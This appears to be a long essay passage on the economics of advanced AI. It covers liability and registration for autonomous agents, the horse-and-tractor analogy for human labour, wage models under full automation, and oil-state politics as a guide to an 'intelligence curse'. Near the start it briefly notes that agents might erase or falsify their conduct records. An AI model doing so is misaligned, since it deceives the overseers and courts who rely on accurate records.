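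A register could also help before anything goes wrong, by letting businesses refuse agents that aren't on it. It might record each agent's past conduct. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should put an agent on a permanent blacklist, and warn that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records. They also suggest licences for agents working in fields such as law or finance, much like those for human professionals.

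Their alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, as the law came to allow with corporations, provided it has assets a court can seize. This would work even if the agent's principal had disappeared, when registration might not. But new companies are cheap to form, and software can run a hundred as easily as one. Suppose a business with $1 million causes $500,000 of harm. A single company could pay in full. If the owner had split the business into a hundred companies with $10,000 each, and one of them caused the harm, the victims would get $10,000. A rule that forced the companies into groups of three would raise this only to $30,000. The economist Claudio Zucca makes the general argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

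Zucca also explains why insurance may be difficult. An insurer might cover 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing $100,000 of damage, for an average cost of $1 million a year. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the insurer will rarely face more than 20 claims in a year, and it can charge each agent a little over $1,000. But if they all run on one model, and the risk comes from a single fault in that model, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $100 million in a year when the fault causes damage. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

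The model's developer is best placed to find that fault. A yearly test costing $200,000 that would catch it is worthwhile, because it prevents an average of $1 million of damage. But a developer who had to pay for only 5% of the damage would save just $50,000 by testing, and might not run the test. Zucca argues that current law makes developers pay for only a small fraction of the damage, which is a good reason to increase their share.

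Arbel and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about liability for agents themselves. *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. They argue that agents in control of a company's money will share it only with other agents that have the same goals, so the company will behave like a single agent that wants to keep its money and can be influenced by the threat of a fine. This gives courts somebody to sue and deter, but it assumes that the agents have fairly stable goals and need money to achieve them. Truth Terminal's posts about memes, for example, would be hard to deter with a fine. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject machine corporations and recommend registration and control by human beings.

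Qu and colleagues prefer a combination, in which courts can freeze or seize an agent's funds and the people who enabled it or profited from it remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. This seems the most promising because it doesn't depend on finding the founder. A hosting company that might have to pay for the harm would have a reason to ask whether anyone was still in charge of the translation service, and to demand proof of insurance. It is hard to decide how much to require of hosts. A host could make basic checks cheaply, but if it were liable for every mistake, it would probably turn away small businesses with good agents.

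Such rules would require most companies to name a human, but they could not make the companies depend on that person's work. The member of an AIC could meet every legal requirement by supplying capital, keeping the insurance up to date and collecting the profits. People without capital would still have to sell their labour.

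## Working horses and the future price of human labour

Wages depend partly on what it would cost to get the work done without people. The economist Wassily Leontief made this point by comparing workers with horses in a 1983 essay, reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015). Tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and Leontief expected computers to do something similar to people. Older machines had replaced muscles but needed people to guide them, so wages rose as machinery improved. Computers were replacing mental work as well. Workers could delay their replacement by accepting lower wages, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the switch to tractors, but only up to a point, because both people and horses have to eat.

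### From 26 million horses to 3 million

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, write that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the website LessWrong, explains why, using examples from England. Trains from Liverpool to Manchester cut the number of daily coaches on the route from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains could go only where there were rails, so horses still had to take passengers and goods to the station, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

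Petrol engines could go from door to door, so they did not need horses to finish the journey. They replaced horses first in cities and mines. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of American horses not on farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. On farms, the number of horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960.

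Farm horses lasted longer because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do this went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres soon made tractors better at hauling. The decline in horses and mules sped up after 1940, although about four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor that year still kept some, and a farmer at the time could reasonably have concluded that animals and tractors worked best together. According to Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, numbers fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, by 46% in the 1940s and by 57% in the eight years after 1950. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year.

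Rising demand for a kind of work helps those who do it only if nothing else can do it more cheaply. It did not help horses on American farms, where pulling power grew more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, on roughly the same area of crops, because tractors supplied all of the growth. Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing out that the amount of work is not fixed, and they call the opposite belief the "lump of labour fallacy", but the amount of work for horses wasn't fixed either.

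### Ownership, votes and new kinds of work

People have several protections that horses lacked. They can own capital, so they may gain from the machines that replace them, though Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that the poorest half of the population has rarely owned more than about 5% of a country's wealth. People are also the economy's customers, but firms can sell to one another and to wealthy owners, so being a customer mainly protects people who have money from a source other than work.

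They can also vote. Leontief joked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the military budget. His serious proposal was to share out the remaining work through shorter hours and to supplement wages with public payments. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt, while horses accepted their fate without protest. (The section on oil states looks at how much influence people keep when a government does not need their work.)

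Some customers also want to deal with a person. People go to a play or a football match to see what other humans can do, and regulars at a bar may value the barman more than the beer. Horses have kept similar work. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, almost all for recreation. That is more than in 1960, but far fewer than when farms needed them to pull ploughs.

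*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) answers Leontief differently. It argues that people, unlike horses, are better than machines at new and more complex tasks. If the economy keeps creating such tasks, employment and the labour share (the fraction of national income paid for human work) can stay stable despite rapid automation. Events after Leontief's warning are consistent with this. The American unemployment that worried him was above 10% in late 1982, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that it later fell to 5.5% or lower several times.

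This answer fails if machines become as good as people at learning new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that people already did. For example, writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wanted, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that could do all the small tasks could do a new job as soon as someone invented it.

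### Comparative advantage and the cost of oats

Many economists still doubt that people could run out of useful work, because of *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than another producer would. Even a producer that is worse at making everything can have one. The LessWrong essay illustrates this with a horse and a tractor.

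| | Ploughing in a day | Hauling in a day | Hauling given up to plough one acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 acre | 5 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |
| Tractor | 5 acres | 50 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |

The tractor is better than the horse at both ploughing and hauling, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Suppose a farmer has to plough three acres a day and can sell any hauling capacity left over. With the tractor alone, the farmer sells 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the farmer sells 30. If the horse hauls instead, the farmer sells only 25. The horse is therefore useful, and would be even if the tractor were a hundred times better at both jobs.

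But a horse costs money to keep. If hauling sells for 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse's ploughing adds 50 cents a day, which is enough to cover an upkeep of 40 cents. If competition from other tractors then pushes the hauling price down to 3 cents, the horse adds only 30 cents, and the farmer does better without it. The horse still has the same comparative advantage in ploughing, but that only determines which job it should do, not whether its work covers its upkeep.

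People who trade with machines can likewise be better off than they would be on their own with the same land and tools, yet still not earn enough to live on.

Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save the horse. In the comments below the essay, its author suggests that the costs of stables, vets and the farmer's time did not fall in the same way. The author concedes that this weakens the comparison with AI, which might make a much wider range of things cheaper. A worker whose pay falls by half is no worse off if everything he buys also costs half as much. Housing is the most obvious expense that might not get cheaper, because AI can't make more land in the places where people want to live.

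### What it costs to replace an hour of work

The horse's value to the farmer came from the tractor time it saved. A day of the horse's ploughing replaced a fifth of a tractor-day. When hauling sold for 5 cents, a tractor-day was worth $2.50, so the horse was worth 50 cents. Labour that AI can replace has a similar limit:

w ≤ k × p

where *w* is the hourly wage, *k* is the amount of compute needed to do an hour of the person's work and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. If the wage were higher, an employer could save money by buying the compute instead. For physical work, *p* would also have to include the robot and its energy.

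Suppose a specialised chip takes five hours to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Chip-hours needed (k) | Price per chip-hour (p) | Highest possible wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | $4 | $20 |
| Chips become plentiful | 5 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Chips become scarce | 5 | $10 | $50 |
| Chips become scarce but software improves | 1 | $10 | $10 |

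Chips could become scarce because bookkeeping is only one of their uses. If a drug company can earn $10 by using a chip for an hour, nobody will rent that chip out for bookkeeping at $4. The bookkeeper then keeps her job because the chips earn more elsewhere. But scarce chips protect her only while the software stays inefficient. In the last row, chips cost more than twice as much as today, but the most she can earn has halved.

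How long compute could stay scarce depends on what limits it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, points out that a fixed number of chips need not stay expensive, because better software makes each chip do more. In Song's model, the owners of compute keep earning a high return only if the chips' total output has a hard limit and demand keeps reaching that limit. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns for a while, possibly a long while, before becoming an ordinary kind of capital.

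This limit on wages applies only if the machine's work is as good as the person's and the customer does not care who does it. It also does not apply where the law requires a person, such as an accountant who must sign accounts even if she no longer needs to check them. The limit is a maximum, so bookkeepers may earn much less than the chips would cost if thousands of them compete for a few remaining jobs.

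### What happens to wages if machines can do everything?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo works out what could happen if people lose the advantage at new tasks that his earlier work with Acemoglu relied on. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can eventually do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if indefinite economic growth requires either more of it or an indefinite rise in its price. Likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. *Supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck work left entirely to them would eventually hold the economy back. Machines therefore end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may still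 be done only by people, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should each specialise. In his analogy, people are a small country trading with a very large one, the machines. The large country often makes both goods because the small one can't supply enough of either, so the large country's costs set the prices.

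If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is all human work, measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is the output that each unit of compute adds. Competition makes *A* the price of compute, so wages settle at *k* × *A*. They do not fall to zero, because an extra unit of compute always adds something useful. But workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If there is as much compute as human work, workers receive half of all income. If there is 999 times as much, they receive 0.1%.

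Workers' share of income could take some time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power, which would be reached in roughly 16 to 23 years if computing power doubled every year. These numbers are crude, and software often needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job, so workers' share could fall much sooner.

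Restrepo also concludes, more hopefully, that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. Individual workers can still end up worse off. Wages adjust gradually when compute is the limit. But when compute is plentiful and software is the limit, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a job and cut the pay of people who have no other tasks to move to.

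Korinek and Suh's paper sounds much gloomier. They divide work into small tasks that vary in how much computation they need, and assume that machines can do all tasks below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks are complements, which means that doing more of one makes the others more valuable. In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of machinery for every worker, and the tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. If wages and output both start at 1, their formula gives these results:

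| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage | Output per worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 | 43% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

At first, automation is very good for workers. Machines do the automated tasks in abundance, and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. Horses were in a similar position when trains carried passengers between cities but horse-drawn cabs still had to meet them at the station. Once machines do about 82% of the tasks, however, too many workers crowd into the few that remain. Wages then fall by 85% while machines take over just another 9% of the tasks.

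More machinery would postpone the fall. With twenty units per worker instead of ten, wages would not reach the bottom until machines could do about 95% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What they assume | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always some tasks too complex for machines, and a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year | They keep rising at about the pace of the past century |
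| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | They collapse sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task a person can, output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual. They also find that wages could keep growing after machines can do everything, if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges. Slower automation would raise wages too, but the loss of output would grow over time.

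Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Suh less than it seems, because they measure wages against different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AI with those in an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh measure the fall from the peak, when people earn a great deal because machines do most of the other work. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage returns to its level before automation, which fits Restrepo's claim that workers as a group earn no less. But people plan their lives around what they earn, and a family that took out a mortgage when the wage was 6.8 could struggle to repay it after the wage fell back to 1.

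Other economists are more optimistic because they expect production to keep requiring human labour. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can raise wages while reducing workers' share of income, because a smaller share of a much larger output can be more money. They estimate that automation would currently have this effect in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, AI lowers wages only if firms can substitute it for workers far more easily than existing estimates suggest.

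These are good reasons not to treat a falling labour share as proof that workers are getting poorer. But they are weaker evidence about machines that can do everything, because the estimates come from decades when machines could do only some tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example, an economist with data only up to the 82% mark would also conclude that more automation raises wages.

### An equilibrium in which AI and people do not trade

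*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) models an economy in which a fixed amount of money circulates among people and AI agents. Each participant permanently sets what fraction of its money to spend on its own products and what fraction to spend on those of others. Each tries to get as much benefit as possible per round in the long run.

Trade has to be very attractive to last, because people keep the money they spend on their own products but may not get back what they spend on others'. Suppose Ana and Ben have one dollar between them, and Ana gets 1 unit of benefit from each dollar she spends on her own products and 1.9 from each dollar she spends on Ben's. If both spend everything on each other's products, Ana has half the money on average, so she gets 0.95 units a round. If she stops buying from Ben while he keeps buying from her, she ends up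 with the whole dollar and gets 1 unit a round. Ben then has a reason to stop too, and trade ends. Trade between them can last only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from their own.

Cai and colleagues then consider two people and two powerful AI agents, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either agent than from either person. The agents have no reason to buy from people, so any money people spent on the agents would never come back to them. People therefore stop buying from the agents too. Each group trades only within itself, and the agents are useless to people.

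The result depends on the model's assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed, which stops people from cutting their prices to win customers, as a weaker producer normally would. In the example with the horse and the tractor, a farmer would pay the horse's owner 30 cents for ploughing that saved him 50. Cai and colleagues also hold the total supply of money fixed, although they plan to relax this. Their result is more useful as a description of what might happen if AI companies did not want anything people sell, even at very low prices.

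### Could people carry on by themselves?

People who could no longer sell anything to the machines might still sell to one another. A barber could cut a baker's hair in return for bread. Restrepo's zone without AI relies on this idea, as does the trade between humans in Cai and colleagues' paper. But making bread requires wheat, land to grow it on, and energy for the bakery, and Cai and colleagues' model includes none of these.

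When horses lost their work, they also lost the land that fed them. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year. The United States used 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which went to cattle. The pasture could still have fed horses, but landowners could earn more by using it for other animals.

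Suppose that 1,000 people leave the automated economy to farm 1,000 acres, and that each acre yields $10,000 worth of goods a year. An AI company then offers to rent each acre for $15,000 a year and cover it with solar panels. If the farmers own the land, they can refuse and live as before, or accept and have more money without working. If they are tenants, their landlord will probably rent to the company instead, leaving them with nowhere to farm even though they are as good at farming as before.

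Even farmers who own their land would not be fully independent of the outside economy. If investors expect a return of 5%, an acre that can earn $15,000 a year is worth $300,000. A 1% property tax would then take $3,000 of the $10,000 the farmer produces, and the farmer would have to sell something to pay it.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument for higher total wages fails if land or other scarce resources are also essential, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. But he notes that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that AI may increase the supply of energy and usable land. People as a group would therefore not become poorer, provided that they still own the land, though those who own none could. Korinek and Suh find that a shortage of something like minerals could stop growth and make wages collapse.

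AI would not necessarily make land expensive. Song finds that cheaper automated goods raise rents only if people spend less on those goods in total, which leaves them more money to bid for land. In a simple version of Song's model, people have 100 to spend, and whatever they don't spend on automated goods goes to rent. If their spending on automated goods falls from 40 to 20, rent rises from 60 to 80. If automated goods become so attractive that people spend 50 on them, rent falls to 50. However, the model covers only land that people consume, such as a place to live. It leaves out companies that want the same land for solar panels or data centres, so it probably understates the pressure on tenants.

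### The job market in 2026

The job market does not yet look like the market for horses in the 1920s. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs had fallen slightly, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The evidence that AI is displacing workers mainly concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no clear fall in the total number of people employed.

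This pattern fits firms that keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. But higher interest rates or overhiring in the technology industry during the pandemic could also have caused it. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline has another cause.

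Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count is also unreliable, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it leaves out jobs lost when companies stop replacing people who leave. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that employment in construction connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its previous trend. Like the cab horses that waited outside railway stations, some of these builders may have plenty of work only until a machine can do it.

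We cannot tell from these figures what will happen in the long run, because the main theories make similar predictions for the early years. In those years, employment should stay high while some occupations shrink, whether people will always keep an advantage in some tasks or wages are on the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve and will later collapse. The number of horses in America was still growing in 1910, when the machines that would replace them were already on sale.

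Productivity figures can also mislead. Leontief imagined a telephone exchange that replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switchboards. Calls per operator rise steadily and peak just before the last operator leaves, so anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that operators had never been more valuable.

A more informative test would track people's pay in jobs that an AI system can already do from start to finish, and compare it with the cost of running the system. If their wages fell along with the price of compute, the replacement-cost limit would be binding. It would also matter whether people who leave such jobs find new work at similar pay. Few jobs qualify for this test so far, since even the best model tested fails on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

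## Oil states and the influence of people who are not needed

A government that could afford to support people without work might not want to if it no longer needed anything from them. Oil states are the closest real cases, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's revenue.

### How oil can free a government from its citizens

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay. A rent is the difference between what a resource sells for and what it costs to produce, so a barrel of oil that costs $10 to produce and sells for $70 yields a rent of $60. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) explains how this income might make a government less democratic.

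A government with oil money can tax people lightly or not at all. Many historians argue that kings in early modern England and France had to give their subjects a say in government to get more tax from them. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't have to make that bargain. He can spend some of the money on public jobs and subsidies, which give people a reason to keep quiet, and he can stop business associations and other groups from becoming independent of the state. If people protest anyway, he can afford more soldiers. The economy can also grow without many educated, specialised workers, so the government has less reason to pay for schools, and fewer people have skills that would be missed if they went on strike.

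The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, did not accept the first step. He found little evidence that taxation had led people in the Middle East to demand accountability. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He allowed for differences in income, religion, past democracy and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil's importance to the economy lowered a country's score by 0.49 points over five years. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose 1.5 points.

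Oil exports were linked to a larger loss of democracy in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicts a fall in the democracy score of 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of other minerals were also linked to less democracy, but exports of food were not. This fits the argument, since farming employs many people and usually brings the state little rent.

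Ross's evidence on the individual steps is weaker. When he took taxes into account, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Government spending and military budgets each accounted for 6% or 7%. Most of the effect remained unexplained, perhaps because these were crude measures of what governments do with oil money. In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that essentially compares each country with itself over time. This is a serious weakness, because oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil.

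In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons over a much longer period, going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil and minerals had made countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on these resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

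Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate the paper cites, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

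Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country results have no control group. If patients who take a drug recover more slowly than similar patients who don't, the drug may be harmful even though everyone is getting better. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed start year. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross reply that governments took control of their oil at different times, so no single year is right for all of them, but they concede that they cannot prove this takeover caused the change. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust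 long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and freedom, and they dispute the result for the years after 1980.

### What happens when the oil runs down

If oil money makes governments less answerable to their people, losing it should make them more answerable. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of this may reflect a wider trend, since much of the world was becoming more democratic at the time. But after 15 years, their democracy scores were also about 9 percentage points higher than the general trend among oil producers would predict. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the gain was about 13 points.

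Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the ten years after the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Killings and torture by the authorities did not increase, and after ten years they declined. This is probably the best evidence that oil money matters, because the timing of a peak depends partly on geology and is hard to predict.

These governments may have become more democratic because they ran out of money for subsidies and loyal soldiers, rather than because they needed their people again. If governments listen only when they can't afford to buy people off or suppress them, a very rich government in an automated economy would have little reason to listen, even if it still needed some workers.

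In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of 12 countries whose oil discoveries had peaked with a weighted mix of similar countries that had not reached such a peak. After the peak, democracy was on average 8% lower than in the comparison. This does not necessarily contradict the result above, because oil companies usually find a field years before it reaches full production, so a government can still be getting richer after discoveries peak. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers who expect less new oil guard what remains more closely.

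### Norway and the order of events

Masi and Ricciuti found no harm to democracy from oil discoveries in India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic when discoveries peaked. Norway is the most famous case of this kind. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with honest officials and an inquisitive press. It was also fairly rich and did not urgently need new revenue.

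Norway alone is weak evidence because it differs from Nigeria in many ways. Comparing towns within Brazil is fairer because they share a national government. A formula gives coastal towns royalties from offshore oil according to their location and population, so mayors can't influence the amount. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers 939 of these towns over four elections. It uses local taxes as a share of each town's economy to measure how strong the town's institutions were before the windfall.

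In towns with weak institutions, a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 30% of mayors were re-elected on average. Mayors in these towns hired more staff and spent more on administration and campaigns. In towns with strong institutions, royalties had no significant effect on re-election.

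A town that collects a lot of local tax may have good auditors, but it also depends more on its residents' income. The main result therefore can't separate the effect of good institutions from the effect of needing taxpayers. Bhavnani and colleagues got similar results when they counted local councils that supervise public services, which suggests that oversight matters too. Even the mayors who spent royalties on winning votes still needed those votes, so a resident with nothing else to offer could get a job out of an election.

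An oil-dependent country can become a stable democracy without starting with good political institutions. Schmoll and Swenson (2023), in *Avoiding the Political Resource Curse*, give the example of Timor-Leste. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, argue that the threats to democracy in newly oil-rich Guyana come mainly from its ethnic divisions and winner-take-all elections. It is still safest, though, to have working courts and elections before the oil money arrives.

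### The Intelligence Curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine apply the rentier argument to AI that can do people's jobs. They argue that governments and companies now invest in people because people pay taxes, earn profits for their employers and can threaten those in power. Once AI supplies the income, spending on schools and salaries would no longer bring a return. Parents might still want a human teacher, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for one, and parents without wages couldn't pay either. Companies, like those in Critch's production web, would not need ordinary customers.

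Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries, factories and armies, and AI could eventually replace those people too. Laine's earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that society as a whole losing its reasons to care about humans is a greater danger than inequality between people.

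Drago and Laine acknowledge that rulers sometimes treat people well without needing their work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which made some rulers share their wealth to survive. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back what he gave once the threat has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

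Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Masi and Ricciuti for the claim that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but the study's main comparison covers only 12 countries and begins when discoveries peak. They also say the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue starts to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30% and 75% of government revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022. This warning sign could mislead, because a government that cut income tax and raised corporate tax would get more of its money from companies even if they still needed all their workers. A better measure would be how much revenue the government would lose if people stopped working.

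A reader on LessWrong complained that *The Intelligence Curse* avoids discussing the risk of human extinction. Drago and Laine answered that catastrophic risks are enough to support their case for making AI safe. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, describes a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. But Carvalho treats this as an unlikely extreme and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, while Drago and Laine present the danger they describe as the default outcome.

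### How AI income differs from oil income

No oil state has gone as far as Drago and Laine fear. Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and even Saudi Arabia needs doctors, builders and soldiers. Suppose a strike halves a government's revenue from everything except oil and automated companies. The government loses 35% of its total revenue if 30% comes from oil, 12.5% if 75% comes from oil, and nothing if all of it comes from automated companies.

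The few people who produce the oil can have a lot of leverage. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah and stopped most of the country's exports. The Shah had spent heavily on his army, but he fell within months, after many soldiers refused to fire on crowds or deserted. Robots in the oilfields and the army would not have gone on strike, disobeyed orders or deserted. This is the strongest reason to think that general automation would be worse than oil, though we can't estimate how much worse from the evidence of oil states.

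Being needed doesn't guarantee influence either. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar but have very little say in how the country is run, while its citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive generous benefits. The migrants' work is essential, but each of them is easy to replace, and the state can send them home. Workers' leverage depends on whether they can strike without being replaced. AI could weaken that leverage long before it made human work worthless, because employers could use it to replace strikers.

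Another difference is who collects the money. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the oil rents. If their explanation is right, profits that stay with AI companies would not have the same effect on governments as oil income collected by the state, though the companies might gain great political influence of their own. The danger to democracy that Ross describes would begin when the state came to depend on those profits. A heavy tax on AI, even one whose proceeds were shared out, would therefore give the government the kind of income that lets it ignore its citizens.

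If many companies compete to sell similar AI, most of the gain may go to their customers through lower prices, leaving few large profits to tax. If three companies earn nearly everything, the government can collect the tax easily, but it may become afraid to offend them. In countries with no leading AI companies, people could lose their wages while the profits went abroad, leaving their governments with neither to tax.

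### What a fund can pay and who can stop it

Norway puts its oil money into a fund that invests abroad. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.5 trillion, or roughly $440,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. The fund lost $31 billion on its investments in the previous three months, mainly because interest rates rose, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

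Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the country's oil fund a year on average, which is what they expect it to earn after inflation. At the fund's present size, that comes to about $13,000 per person. The money goes into the national budget. Even if Norwegians received it directly, it would not replace an ordinary Norwegian wage, although the fund is the largest of its kind in the world.

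A country that wanted a fund to replace wages would need far more. At a 3% annual return, it takes $1 million to pay one person $30,000 a year forever. Paying 340 million Americans that much would take $340 trillion, much more than all American households own today. An automated economy could grow large enough to make this possible, but somebody would first have to put a big share of it into the fund.

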